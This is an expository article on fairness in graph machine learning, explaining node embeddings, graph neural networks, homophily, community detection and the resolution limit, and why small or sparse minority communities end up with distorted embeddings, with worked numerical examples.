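# Fairness in Graph Neural Networks and Node Embeddings: Measuring Disparities Between Majority and Minority Communities

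## Networks, node embeddings and graph neural networks

Fairness in graph machine learning is the study of whether models that learn from networks serve some groups of people worse than others. A network is a set of members and the links between them, such as people and their friendships or papers and their citations. Most current methods first turn each member into a vector, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers called a node embedding, so that members who are related in the network get related vectors. A graph neural network, or GNN, is a model that computes a member's vector by repeatedly combining its features with those of its neighbours. Other programs then use the vectors to classify people, recommend contacts or find communities. The fairness problem arises when the vectors work less well for small or sparse communities than for large, well-connected ones.

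Contact recommendation shows what someone could lose. *GiGL* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes how the messaging app Snapchat finds possible friends for its users. Once a day, a GNN computes a vector for every recently active user, and a search for nearby vectors has become the largest source of candidates. The older system followed links to propose friends of friends.

Now take a user from a small community, say a few hundred speakers of a minority language in a large city. If training puts her vector in among those of the majority, the search returns strangers, and the people she knows from her language school fall below the cut-off. She is probably missing from their lists too. She loses contacts and whatever contacts bring, job leads included. This user is invented, but the engineers at Snap did find that people with few links needed special treatment: where a user's recent interactions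 were too sparse, adding weaker evidence of friendship improved the vector. (Having few links and belonging to a minority are different things, and much of the confusion in this field comes from running them together.)

An average gain can hide a loss of this kind. Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov (2026), in *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation*, report a two-week test on the social network VK, whose graph has 194 million users and 28 billion links. Adding a GNN's score to the recommender raised friend additions from recommendations by 16%. If all users had started with the same number of these additions, the overall gain would also be 16% with five sixths of them gaining 19.2% and the remaining sixth gaining nothing. VK's system also has a known weakness with users who have no links at training time, who get a fallback vector based almost entirely on features such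 as age and gender. A version of the model with only those features scored 0.524 on a ranking test where guessing scores 0.5, while the full model scored 0.628.

### Graphs, degree and homophily

A network, which mathematicians call a graph, is a set of nodes and a set of links, or edges, that each join two nodes. The adjacency matrix A records the links, with one row and one column per node. The entry in row u and column v is 1 if u and v share a link and 0 otherwise. A node's neighbours are the nodes it shares a link with, and its degree is the number of neighbours, which equals the sum of its row in A.

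Homophily is the tendency of links to join nodes of the same group. Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, measure it with the homophily ratio h, the share of all links that join two nodes of one group. On its own the ratio misleads when one group dominates, because most links would then join like with like even if people picked their friends blindly. The assortativity coefficient r corrects for this:

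$$r = \frac{h - h_0}{1 - h_0}$$

Here h₀ is the value h would take if link ends were paired at random. Random pairing gives r = 0, and a network whose links all stay within groups gives r = 1. Using a model of growing networks, *Visibility of minorities in social networks* (2017) shows that even before any algorithm is applied, homophily can restrict links between a minority and the majority and so limit the visibility of the minority's members.

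### Embeddings from random walks

*DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) adapts a method from language modelling that gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar surroundings. In place of sentences, it uses random walks through the network. Each walk moves from a starting node to one of its neighbours, chosen with equal probability, then to one of that node's neighbours, and so on for a fixed number of steps. DeepWalk starts the same number of walks at every node, 80 in the main experiments.

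Each node in a walk then counts as co-occurring with every node within a set number of positions, called the window (10 in those experiments). With a window of 1, the walk Ana, Ben, Caro yields the pairs Ana–Ben and Ben–Caro. A window of 2 adds Ana–Caro, even though Ana and Caro may not be linked. So nodes co-occur often when they share a link or when many short routes connect them.

Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them until each node's vector predicts the nodes it co-occurs with. DeepWalk computes the prediction through a binary tree of nodes, to save time. Grover and Leskovec (2016), in *node2vec*, use a plainer form built on the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The chance of meeting node n near node u is

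$$P(n \mid u) = \frac{\exp(z_n \cdot z_u)}{\sum_{v} \exp(z_v \cdot z_u)}$$

where z stands for a node's vector and the sum runs over all nodes. On a large network that sum costs too much, so training replaces it with a handful of randomly drawn nodes, a shortcut called negative sampling. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, write the resulting loss for a co-occurring pair u and v as

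$$-\log s(z_u \cdot z_v) \;-\; Q \cdot \mathbb{E}_{n}\big[\log s(-z_u \cdot z_n)\big]$$

The function s maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 (an inner product of 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12), n is a random node, and Q is the number of random nodes per pair. Minimising the first term raises the inner product of a co-occurring pair, and minimising the second lowers the inner products of random pairs. Training uses no group labels, so any information about groups in the vectors comes from the links.

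Grover and Leskovec's own contribution is a change to how the walk chooses its next node. Suppose the walk has just moved from node t to node v. Stepping back to t gets weight 1/p, stepping to a node that is also a neighbour of t gets weight 1, and stepping further away from t gets weight 1/q. DeepWalk is the special case p = q = 1. Suppose v has four neighbours, consisting of t, one neighbour of t, and two nodes further out. With p = 1, the walk moves outward with probability 2/3 when q = 0.5 and 1/3 when q = 2.

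The choice of q changes which nodes count as similar. Grover and Leskovec tried both settings on a network of the 77 characters in *Les Misérables*, with links between characters who appear together. Clustering the vectors at q = 0.5 grouped characters by subplot. At q = 2, the clusters followed roles, with characters who bridge subplots in one cluster and peripheral characters mostly in another. A setting tuned for accuracy can therefore affect whether a minority member's nearest vectors belong to members of her own community or to people in similar positions elsewhere.

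### One layer of a graph neural network

DeepWalk and node2vec store a separate vector for each node, so a node that joins after training has none. A GNN learns a rule for computing vectors from features and links, and the rule applies to newcomers as well. In one simple version, which Hamilton and colleagues discuss, a layer does this to node v:

$$h_v^{new} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( W \cdot \frac{1}{d_v + 1}\Big( h_v + \sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u \Big) \right)$$

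Here N(v) is the set of node v's neighbours, d_v is v's degree, and h is a node's current vector, which starts as its raw features. The layer averages v's vector with those of its neighbours, multiplies the average by a matrix W, and then applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W is learned during training and is the same for every node. With a single feature, a node with value 3 and neighbours with values 6 and 9 averages to 6, and a W of 0.5 turns that into 3. A second layer repeats the operation on the new vectors, so neighbours of neighbours also contribute. Training can minimise either the same co-occurrence loss as before or the error on a labelled task.

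*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses a slightly different formula. It weights each neighbour u by one over the square root of (d_v + 1)(d_u + 1), so that a neighbour with many links counts for less. Where all nodes have the same degree, the two formulas agree. Hamilton and colleagues' main design, GraphSAGE, keeps the node's own vector separate from the neighbours' average and applies W to both, which improved accuracy significantly in their tests. This separation also partly protects the node's own information from being lost in the averaging. The systems at VK and Snapchat use attention, in which training also sets how much each neighbour counts.

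The older embeddings are still useful. Zhao and colleagues found that combining them with GNNs helped in several applications at Snap, and note that random-walk embeddings can do better than GNNs when nodes have few features.

### Three uses of the vectors

Node classification predicts a label for each node, usually by training a simple classifier on the vectors. Perozzi and colleagues used DeepWalk to predict the interests of 10,312 bloggers this way. With half the bloggers labelled, DeepWalk scored 41.0% on an accuracy measure that pools all decisions, but 27.3% when every interest counted equally, however few bloggers held it. A drop like that usually means that the classifier is less accurate on rare categories. Kipf and Welling trained the graph neural network and the classifier together, with as few as 20 labelled papers per subject in a citation network.

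Link prediction scores a pair of nodes by how likely they are to have, or to form, a link. The usual score is the inner product of the two nodes' vectors, and a recommender shows each user the highest-scoring candidates. Utushkin and colleagues compute two vectors per user, one for receiving suggestions and one for being suggested, because the same person plays both roles. A user can receive poor suggestions or never be suggested to anyone, and measuring only one of these problems can miss the other.

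Community detection looks for sets of nodes that have more links among themselves than to the rest of the network. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Graph Learning*, explain that random-walk embeddings suit this task because nodes that often appear together in walks end up close together, so grouping vectors by distance tends to recover communities. A common tool is k-means, which places k centres among the vectors, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats the last two steps. The analyst has to choose k, and the resulting groups are unlabelled.

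### The example network

A small invented network makes the measures in the following sections easier to check by hand. It has 100 majority nodes and 20 minority nodes, each with ten links. Each majority node has nine links to its own group and one to the minority, and each minority node has five links to each group. There are 100 links between the groups, whether counted from the majority side (100 × 1) or the minority side (20 × 5). Counting the links within a group node by node counts each link twice, so there are 100 × 9 / 2 = 450 links within the majority and 20 × 5 / 2 = 50 within the minority.

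| Pairs of nodes | Links | Possible pairs | Share that have a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the majority | 450 | 4,950 | 0.091 |
| Both in the minority | 50 | 190 | 0.263 |
| One in each group | 100 | 2,000 | 0.050 |

The homophily ratio is 500/600, or 0.83. Random pairing of link ends would already give 0.72, so the assortativity coefficient is only 0.4. The minority is homophilic even though half its links leave the group, because only 19 of the 119 other nodes (16%) belong to the minority, yet they make up 50% of a minority node's neighbours. The minority is also almost three times as dense as the majority. A random step from a minority node leaves the group half the time, compared with one time in ten for a majority node. All nodes have the same degree, so no gap between the groups in this network can come from one group having more links per person.

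The stochastic block model produces random networks of the same general shape. Its parameters are the number of communities, the community of every node, and a symmetric table B with one probability for each pair of communities. The model links each pair of nodes u and v independently with probability B(c(u), c(v)), where c(u) is the community of u. With communities of 100 and 20 nodes and the last column of the table above as B, every node has ten links on average, though a node's degree will typically differ from ten by about three in any one network. The example network has no such random variation, which makes the arithmetic simpler but the network less realistic.

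### Representation, prediction and outcome

A disparity between the two groups can appear in the vectors, in the predictions a program makes from them, or in what then happens to people. In the vectors, one can measure whether the true pattern of links is preserved as faithfully for the minority as for the majority. In the predictions, one can compare the share of each group's real friends who reach the top of a list. Chen and colleagues sort fairness measures partly along this line, with separate classes for embeddings and for predictions. In *Fairness in Graph Mining*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2022) give the example of a recommender that shows fewer jobs to members of an under-represented ethnic group. This is a disparity in predictions, and whether it affects who ends up employed is a separate question.

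The distinction matters in practice because systems do further processing between one stage and the next. At VK, the inner product of two vectors is only one input to a second ranking model, and other programs have already chosen the candidates. Both the ranking model and the candidate selection could shrink or widen a gap in the vectors. Snap also uses its friendship vectors to detect bad actors, so the same weakness in a minority's vectors might deprive one user of a few friend suggestions and bring another under suspicion.

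Outcomes are the hardest of the three to study, and much of the work on them uses simulation. In *Link recommendations*, Ferrara, Karimi and colleagues (2022) ran five recommenders, one of them built on node2vec, on synthetic networks of 1,000 nodes. In each of 30 rounds, every node gained a link to its top suggestion and dropped another at random. Recommendations could lower the minority's share of the most important nodes, especially where both groups preferred links to the other group, but the effect varied with the algorithm, the level of homophily and the size of the minority. All the recommenders except node2vec tended to favour nodes that were already popular. Because every simulated user accepts every suggestion, the experiment isolates the algorithms' effect on network structure and does not show how real people would respond.

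## What counts as a group, a community and a minority

Ferrara and colleagues found that recommendations lower a minority's share of important nodes. Measuring that share requires first deciding which nodes form the minority. This is easy in simulations, because the researcher assigns the groups before drawing any links. In a real network, the same people can be divided in several ways, and a person in the smaller group under one division may be in the larger group under another.

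### Four ways to divide the nodes

A sensitive group consists of the nodes that share a value of a protected attribute, such as gender, ethnicity or region. The attribute comes from outside the network, and the group's members need not be linked to each other. A ground-truth community is also defined by a label, such as a department, but researchers expect its members to be densely linked and use the label to check an algorithm's output. A detected community is one that an algorithm infers from the links. Researchers can also group nodes by structural position, such as whether they have few or many links, or whether they belong to a well-connected core or its periphery.

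Fairness research switches rather freely between these divisions. In *FairSNA*, a survey of fairness in social network analysis, Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy (2022) note that fair methods take their communities either from protected attributes or from a detection algorithm, and the two can give quite different groups. In *Enhancing Structural Minority Visibility in Link Recommendations*, Potka, Li and colleagues point to professional circles and hobby clubs, whose members are densely linked without sharing any obvious attribute.

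Sensitive groups can differ from ground-truth communities. In schools, for example, race is a sensitive attribute, while year group is an obvious choice of ground truth. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) point out in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks* that how well an algorithm is judged to perform can depend on which of these attributes a researcher picks. A sensitive group can also be small without being peripheral. *Visibility of minorities in social networks* analyses a network of sexual contacts in which sex workers outnumber sex buyers by 10,106 to 6,624, yet buyers are over-represented among the people with the most contacts.

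Two more cases come from a 34-member karate club that Wayne Zachary studied as it split in two. Researchers usually treat the faction each member joined as the ground-truth community. One man had more ties to the president's side but joined the instructor's, because he was two weeks from his black belt exam and would otherwise have had to start again as a novice. Most algorithms put him with the president, so his detected community differs from his ground-truth community. The factions also don't match groups based on structural position, since each faction had leaders and followers.

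A node's detected community is also different from its structural position. Someone with a single link to a large cluster is peripheral but belongs, if anywhere, to a large community, while twenty people who all know each other are well connected but form a small one. Confusing the two can do harm. Detection algorithms tend to leave out nodes with few links, so a method called CLAN uses attributes to move the members of very small detected communities into larger ones. This helps the poorly connected nodes, but de Vink, Takes and Saxena (2025) object in *Quantifying Group Fairness in Community Detection* that it may also dissolve real minority communities, because these are detected as small communities too.

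Any list of groups fixed in advance may miss the ones that an embedding serves badly. *Fairness in Network Representation by Latent Structural Heterogeneity in Observational Data* (Du, Pei and colleagues, 2020) therefore searches for groups instead. It trains one embedding on all the links and others on subsets of links that share some combination of attributes, then reports the subsets whose embeddings differ most from the overall one. In its New York taxi data, the links are about a million trips and the attributes include the weather, so a group is a set of trips rather than people. A large difference is only a hint of unfairness, because trips in the rain may simply follow a different pattern.

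### Size, density and conductance

De Vink and colleagues compare communities by three properties. Size is the number of nodes. Density is the share of possible links inside the community that exist, and conductance is the share of the community's link ends that belong to links leaving it. For a community of n nodes with l links inside, c links leaving and a total degree of d,

$$\text{density} = \frac{l}{n(n-1)/2}, \qquad \text{conductance} = \frac{c}{d}$$

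The total degree d equals 2l + c, since each internal link has both ends inside. In the example network, the majority has 1,000 link ends, the minority has 200, and 100 links connect the two.

| Property | Majority | Minority | Which looks disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 100 | 20 | Minority |
| Average degree | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| Density | 450/4,950 = 0.09 | 50/190 = 0.26 | Majority |
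| Conductance | 100/1,000 = 0.1 | 100/200 = 0.5 | Minority |

A study of bias against sparse communities would treat the majority as the group at risk, while a study of bias against small or open communities would treat the minority as at risk.

Density and conductance both depend heavily on community size, so the comparison is less informative than it looks. If each member of a community of n people has k links inside it, the density is k/(n − 1). Minority members have five such links out of 19 possible, and majority members have nine out of 99. To match the minority's density, each majority member would need 26 links inside the group. Large communities in social networks tend to be sparse because people do not make five times as many friends when their community is five times as large.

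Conductance has a similar problem. When a network has only two groups, the same links leave both, so the group with fewer link ends always has the higher conductance. Pairing link ends at random would give the minority a conductance of 0.83 and the majority 0.17. Both actual values are 60% of those figures, so the two groups are equally closed relative to chance. The raw gap still matters for random walks, because a walk in the minority is five times as likely to leave at the next step as a walk in the majority. But the gap is not evidence that minority members care less about their own group.

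### Labels and true communities

Evaluations of community detection usually treat labels as the right answer. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compares the output of popular algorithms with the labels in a collection of real networks and finds a poor match for every method. Peel and colleagues argue that the poor match does not prove the algorithms are all bad, because labels and true communities are different things.

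Their argument begins with the goal of community detection, which is to recover the true communities. These are the grouping that shaped the links in the process that produced the network. An algorithm receives only the finished network and has to infer the grouping from it.

The next premise is that working back from a network to the process that produced it has no unique answer. Suppose two sets of five people are each fully linked inside, with one link between the sets. A process that favours links within two communities could have produced this network. So could a process with no communities that tosses a coin for every pair of people, although it would very rarely do so. Peel and colleagues prove that the same ambiguity affects every network. Two communities are a far more plausible explanation here than chance, but that judgement rests on an assumption about how networks form, which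 the links alone cannot justify.

In real networks, moreover, nobody observes the process or the true communities. Researchers have labels instead, which somebody recorded for some other purpose, and nothing guarantees that these coincide with the groups that shaped the links. If an algorithm's output then disagrees with the label, there are four possible explanations:

- The label has nothing to do with the links.
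- The label and the output reflect different aspects of the network.
- The network has no communities, or is too sparse for any algorithm to find them.
- The algorithm performed badly.

A low score has several possible explanations and does not show which one is correct, though most studies assume that the algorithm performed badly. Peel and colleagues conclude that labels should not serve as a benchmark for algorithms, and that ground truth exists only in synthetic networks, where the researcher plants the communities.

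In the karate club network, for example, the best fit of a two-group stochastic block model separates leaders from followers, and the division into factions is the second-best fit. A variant that allows for differences in degree comes closer to the factions, so it is the better method when judged by the faction labels. If Zachary had recorded only the names of the club's four officers, the plain model might have scored better on the same network.

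Peel and colleagues also prove a "No Free Lunch" theorem, which shows that all community detection methods have the same accuracy when averaged over every possible problem. This seems less important for fairness, because the average includes vast numbers of problems that never arise in practice, and one method can still be best on a narrower class, such as certain kinds of social network.

Labels remain useful for describing a network, and Peel and colleagues propose a test of whether a given set of labels is related to the links. It calculates how many bits are needed to record the network when the chance of a link depends on the labels, then repeats the calculation with the labels randomly shuffled. The example network takes about 2,972 bits without groups and 2,906 with the majority and minority labels. Shuffled labels would typically save only a bit or so, so the real labels are clearly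 related to the links. When Peel and colleagues tested five attributes of the lawyers in a firm, several passed, so the test doesn't single out any one of them as the ground truth. The lawyers' law schools did not pass, because between 13% and 92% of shuffled labels did at least as well, depending on whether the links stood for friendship, shared work or advice.

Whether a group is also a community in the links affects the explanation for a disparity more than the harm it causes. Suppose an algorithm recovers 90% of a large department but 50% of a small one. The algorithm may be biased against small communities, or the small department may never have been a community in the links because its staff mostly work with people elsewhere. If the university allocates money by detected community, the small department loses in both cases, but a better algorithm would help only in the first. Sensitive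 groups don't have to be related to the links. For example, gender can matter to the fairness of a recommender even in a network where it has no influence on who knows whom.

### Modularity and the resolution limit

Using detected communities avoids doubtful labels but makes the groups depend on the algorithm. Many algorithms, including the widely used Louvain method, search for the division of the nodes with the highest modularity. As Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007), in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write it, modularity is

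$$Q = \sum_{s} \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right]$$

where the sum runs over the communities, L is the number of links in the network, l_s is the number inside community s, and d_s is the total degree of its members. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the community, and the second is the share that random pairing of link ends would put there.

In the example network, the majority contributes 450/600 − (1,000/1,200)² = 0.056. The minority contributes 50/600 − (200/1,200)², which is also 0.056, so the division has a modularity of 0.11. Fortunato and Barthélemy regard values above 0.3 or 0.4 as a clear sign of communities, and add that even random networks can reach high values by chance. An algorithm that maximises modularity might therefore divide the example network quite differently. Fortunato and Barthélemy also use a test that requires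 more of a community's link ends to stay inside it than to leave. The minority is borderline on this test, because 100 of its link ends stay inside and 100 leave.

A more serious problem appears when small communities sit in a large network. Merging communities A and B, with l_AB links between them, changes modularity by

$$\Delta Q = \frac{l_{AB}}{L} - \frac{d_A d_B}{2L^2}$$

Merging A and B raises modularity if l_AB is greater than d_A d_B / 2L, the number of links that random pairing would put between them. This number shrinks as the rest of the network grows, even if A and B don't change. Once it drops below one, a single link between the two communities is enough for merging them to raise modularity. Fortunato and Barthélemy call this the resolution limit.

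They illustrate it with a ring of cliques, which are sets of nodes that all link to one another. Each clique has five nodes, ten internal links and one link to each of its two neighbours, so its nodes' degrees add up to 22. Only the number of cliques varies in the table.

| Cliques in the ring | Links in the network | Links expected between neighbouring cliques | Q, cliques separate | Q, cliques in pairs |
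|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 220 | 1.10 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| 24 | 264 | 0.92 | 0.867 | 0.871 |
| 30 | 330 | 0.73 | 0.876 | 0.888 |

With 20 cliques, treating each clique as its own community scores higher than merging the cliques in pairs. With more than 22, merging scores higher, even though each clique is still as densely connected as a community can be and nothing near it has changed.

Communities of unequal size are more relevant to fairness. Fortunato and Barthélemy also consider a network of roughly 400 links, made up of two cliques with 20 nodes each and two with five, joined by single links. Random pairing would put about 180 links between the large cliques but only 0.6 between the small ones, so a single link is enough for modularity maximisation to merge the small cliques with each other, but not the large ones. The small cliques are no longer identified as separate communities,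 even though all four cliques are fully connected internally.

The problem can also affect real networks. In a social network of 67 people, Fortunato and Barthélemy found ten communities by maximising modularity, and 21 in total when they applied the same procedure inside each of the ten. In a network of 409,687 products on Amazon, they estimated that over 95% of the communities reported by earlier researchers were small enough that they could be mergers. These figures show where mergers may have occurred, but not whether the finer divisions are the true ones. Fortunato and Barthélemy warn that splitting communities in this way is not a safe procedure.

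Repeated splitting can still work. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) describes a hierarchical method that merges cliques in a ring of 24 at its first level and correctly separates them at its second, in all three runs shown. Another option is to maximise a different quantity, such as the Constant Potts Model, which is free of the resolution limit under a published definition. The definition requires, roughly, that the best division of a network remains the best when some of its communities are analysed on their own. *Axioms for Distanceless Graph Partitioning* (2023) shows that meeting this definition guarantees little. A method that returns each connected piece of a network as one community meets it, but would report the whole ring of cliques as a single community.

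When a fairness test takes its groups from a detection algorithm, the algorithm may already have merged small communities with their neighbours. Potka and colleagues, for example, define a structural minority by running Louvain, or the related Leiden algorithm for directed networks, and pooling the smallest communities, such as the smallest 15%. A merged community may no longer be among the smallest, in which case its members count as part of the majority. The pooled minority need not be a community itself, since it may consist of many small communities with no links between them. Saxena and colleagues raise the same concern about link prediction, where a method designed to treat communities fairly may still be unfair to members of small communities that the detection step misses. Scores for community recovery can reveal such mergers, but only where there are trustworthy labels to compare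 with.

### Small groups and disadvantaged groups

Small groups are often disadvantaged in networks, and Saxena and colleagues attribute this to how networks grow. Homophily and the tendency to link with already popular people can together produce a glass ceiling that keeps minority members out of the top ranks even when they are comparable to majority members. Community sizes are also very uneven, so an algorithm tuned for overall accuracy can score well by serving the large communities. Recommendation algorithms can then widen the gap between small and large groups.

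However, small size alone does not put a group at a disadvantage. Karimi, Génois and colleagues (2018), in *Homophily influences ranking of minorities in social networks*, simulated growing networks in which the minority made up 20% of the nodes. When every link joined a minority node to a majority node, the minority held 50% of all link ends, since each link had one end in each group. When nodes had no preference, it held 20%. Homophily reduced its share below 20%, and majority members' degrees grew fastest relative to minority members' when homophily was about 0.8, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference and 1 means that groups never mix. At 1, the minority's share returned to 20%.

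The term "minority" needs care because its definition varies. Karimi, Oliveira and Strohmaier (2022), in *Minorities in networks and algorithms*, define a minority by size alone. They use "marginalization" for being pushed into a powerless position and note that some minorities hold unusually powerful positions. International human rights law has no agreed definition, but the United Nations' *Minority Rights* (2010) quotes an influential one from 1977 by Francesco Capotorti, which requires a group to be both smaller than the rest of the population and non-dominant. The same guide mentions Black South Africans under apartheid, who were a numerical majority in a non-dominant position, so a fairness test that protects whichever group is smaller would have protected white South Africans instead.

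In the networks this literature studies, it is also easy to mistake a smaller group for a disadvantaged one. In the sexual contact network, the buyers are the smaller group, but few people would say they need protecting from the sex workers. In a physics citation network from the same study, papers on classical statistical mechanics are the minority and are heavily under-represented among the most connected papers, but that hardly makes their authors a marginalised group. Saxena and colleagues' running example is a Dutch school class of 17 girls and 9 boys. After removing about a tenth of the friendships, they found that a standard link prediction score was lower for the removed friendships among the boys than for those among the girls. The class had only 63 friendships, so this result rests on a handful of links. Even a much larger sample would establish only that the score works less well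 for the smaller group. It would take other evidence to show whether boys are at a disadvantage in that school.

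## Why small and sparse communities are embedded differently

When a link prediction score does worse for the boys in one school class, the cause could be chance, since the data contain only 63 friendships. Chuang and Chaintreau (2025), in *Information Loss and Disparate Effects in Network Embeddings*, give a reason to expect some difference between groups even in very large networks. They show that when a simple embedding method is applied to a network of two communities, the vectors overstate how densely linked both communities are, usually by more for the smaller or sparser one. The method is simpler than DeepWalk or node2vec, so the result doesn't apply directly to them, but it depends on a property of inner products that many embedding methods share.

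### Two communities and a simple training method

The networks come from a stochastic block model with two communities. Community 1 contains a fraction a of the nodes, and community 2 contains the remaining 1 − a. Two nodes are linked with probability p if both are in community 1, r if both are in community 2, and q if they are in different communities.

Training repeatedly draws a batch of nodes, with every node equally likely, and looks at all pairs in the batch, linked or not. This is uniform vertex sampling. For each pair, the method takes the inner product y of the two vectors and converts it into a predicted link probability s(y), where s is the same function as in DeepWalk's and node2vec's training loss, with s(0) = 0.5. The penalty, called cross-entropy, is −log s(y) if the pair has a link and −log(1 − s(y)) if it does not. Over many pairs with a true link probability of x, the average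 penalty is

$$\ell(y, x) = \log(1 + e^{y}) - x\,y$$

The slope of this curve is s(y) − x, so the penalty is smallest when the predicted probability s(y) equals the true probability x. This happens when the inner product y equals log(x/(1 − x)), the log-odds of a link. Log-odds are negative for any probability below one half. For example, a link probability of 0.1 requires an inner product of about −2.2.

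### Why inner products within a group cannot be negative

In a large group, no set of vectors can give every pair an inner product of −2.2. Two vectors can point in opposite directions, and three can point 120 degrees apart, but a thousand vectors cannot all point away from one another. More exactly, the average inner product over all pairs in a group, with each member also paired with itself, is the squared length of the group's average vector:

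$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{u}\sum_{v} z_u \cdot z_v = \left\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_u z_u \right\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

In a large group, pairs of a node with itself hardly affect the average inner product, as long as the vectors have limited length. The average over pairs of distinct nodes therefore cannot fall noticeably below zero. If all these pairs have the same inner product, their predicted link probability is at least about 0.5, however sparse the group is.

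Pairs do end up with the same inner product in the limit of a very large network. Davison and Austern (2021), in *Asymptotics of Network Embeddings Learned via Subsampling*, prove that, for nearly all pairs, the inner product then depends only on the communities of the two nodes. Call it K₁ within community 1, K₃ within community 2 and K₂ between them. K₁ and K₃ are the squared lengths of the two communities' average vectors, and K₂ is the inner product of those averages. Since an inner product can never be larger in size than the product of the two lengths, the three numbers must satisfy

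$$K_1 \ge 0, \qquad K_3 \ge 0, \qquad K_2^2 \le K_1 K_3$$

A table of inner products that meets these conditions is called positive semi-definite. Adding dimensions does not help, because the conditions hold for vectors with any number of dimensions, and two are enough for two communities.

Davison and Austern solved the case of two equally large communities with the same internal link probability p and a link probability q between them. If p > q and p + q < 1, the embedding vectors give a link probability of (1 + p − q)/2 within communities and (1 − p + q)/2 between them. A network with p = 0.1 and q = 0 therefore gets 0.55 and 0.45, as does one with p = 0.3 and q = 0.2. The embedding preserves the difference between p and q but not their level. When the communities are equal, this distortion is the same for both, so a disparity can appear only when they differ in size or density.

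### Full, partial and no loss of information

In the general case, training minimises the average penalty over all pairs,

$$a^2\,\ell(K_1, p) + 2a(1-a)\,\ell(K_2, q) + (1-a)^2\,\ell(K_3, r)$$

subject to the three conditions. The weights are the shares of pairs that fall within community 1, between the communities and within community 2. Chuang and Chaintreau show that the solution takes one of three forms.

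The vectors reproduce all three probabilities when the log-odds of p, q and r already meet the conditions. This requires p and r to be at least one half, and the squared log-odds of q to be smaller than the product of the log-odds of p and r. No large social network is anywhere near this dense, since the average member would need links to at least half of their own community.

At the other extreme, all inner products are zero and the embedding contains no trace of the communities. To see when this happens, start from zero and give the vectors of community 1 a small length α in some direction and those of community 2 a small length β in the opposite direction. (If q is above one half, the directions should be the same.) The penalty changes by approximately

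$$\left(\tfrac12 - p\right)(a\alpha)^2 \;-\; 2\left(\tfrac12 - q\right)(a\alpha)\big((1-a)\beta\big) \;+\; \left(\tfrac12 - r\right)\big((1-a)\beta\big)^2$$

The first and last terms penalize longer vectors, which raise predicted probabilities within each community that are already too high. The middle term rewards separating the communities. If p and r are at most one half and (½ − q)² ≤ (½ − p)(½ − r), no choice of lengths makes the reward exceed the penalty, so the vectors stay at zero. In a sparse network, the second condition holds roughly when q is at least the average of p and r. It cannot hold when both communities are homophilic, with q below both p and r, so in that case the vectors do not all stay at zero.

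Nearly all remaining networks, including most social networks one would care about, lose part of the information. For q below one half, the average vectors of the two communities then point in exactly opposite directions, so K₂ = −√(K₁K₃), and the solution satisfies

$$a^2\,(s(K_1) - p) = \mu K_3$$
$$(1-a)^2\,(s(K_3) - r) = \mu K_1$$
$$a(1-a)\,(s(K_2) - q) = \mu\sqrt{K_1 K_3}$$

The number μ ≥ 0 measures how strongly the condition K₂² ≤ K₁K₃ restricts the solution. (The paper's main text misprints K₁ as K₃ in the second equation, but the derivation in its appendix gives the form above.) None of the right-hand sides is negative, so the probabilities decoded from the vectors are never lower than the true ones, and any excess is called densification.

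The example network falls in this case because (0.5 − 0.05)² is 0.20, well above (0.5 − 0.091)(0.5 − 0.263) = 0.10. Inner products are still positive within communities and negative between them, so clustering the vectors could recover each node's community.

### A majority of 70% and a minority of 30%

In Chuang and Chaintreau's example, the majority has 70% of the nodes and the minority has 30%. Two nodes in the same group are linked with probability 0.1, and no links join the two groups. Solving the equations gives the following values.

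| Pairs of nodes | True link probability | Inner product | Decoded probability | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in the majority | 0.10 | 0.082 | 0.521 | 0.421 |
| Both in the minority | 0.10 | 0.381 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| One in each group | 0 | −0.177 | 0.456 | 0.456 |

The square root of 0.082 × 0.381 is 0.177, and each of the three equations gives a μ of about 0.54.

The minority's excess is larger because fewer pairs fall within the minority. Training can separate the groups only by lengthening their vectors in opposite directions, which also raises the predicted probabilities within each group. Pairs within the majority make up 49% of all pairs and pairs within the minority only 9%, so lengthening the minority's vectors raises the average penalty less. The minority's vectors end up with a length of about 0.62, compared with 0.29 for the majority's.

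However, the error common to both groups is far larger than the gap between them. The decoder overstates the link probability by at least 0.42 in either group, and by a further 0.07 for the minority. It predicts links between half of all pairs, when the true share is 5.8%. In a network of 1,000 people, a majority member would have about 70 friends and a minority member about 30, but the decoded probabilities would give each roughly 500. About 320 of the minority member's 500 would be in the majority, where she has no friends. Nobody would run a recommender on these raw probabilities, so the practical importance of the gap depends on how a system corrects the common error.

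### Networks with identical embeddings

The same equations show which networks an embedding cannot tell apart. Hold the inner products fixed and solve for the true probabilities:

$$p = s(K_1) - \frac{\mu K_3}{a^2}, \qquad q = s(K_2) - \frac{\mu\sqrt{K_1K_3}}{a(1-a)}, \qquad r = s(K_3) - \frac{\mu K_1}{(1-a)^2}$$

Every value of μ that keeps the probabilities at zero or above gives a network with the same embedding. As μ falls, all three probabilities rise in a fixed proportion. When q rises by Δ, p rises by ηΔ and r by Δ/η, where

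$$\eta = \frac{1-a}{a}\sqrt{\frac{K_3}{K_1}}$$

Chuang and Chaintreau call such a set of networks an equivalence class. The densification rates of the two communities are η and 1/η, and the excess in community 2 is 1/η² times the excess in community 1. In their example η is 0.92 and 1/η is 1.08, so the minority's excess is about 1.17 times the majority's. Three members of the class are:

| Within the majority | Within the minority | Between the groups |
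|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.46 |

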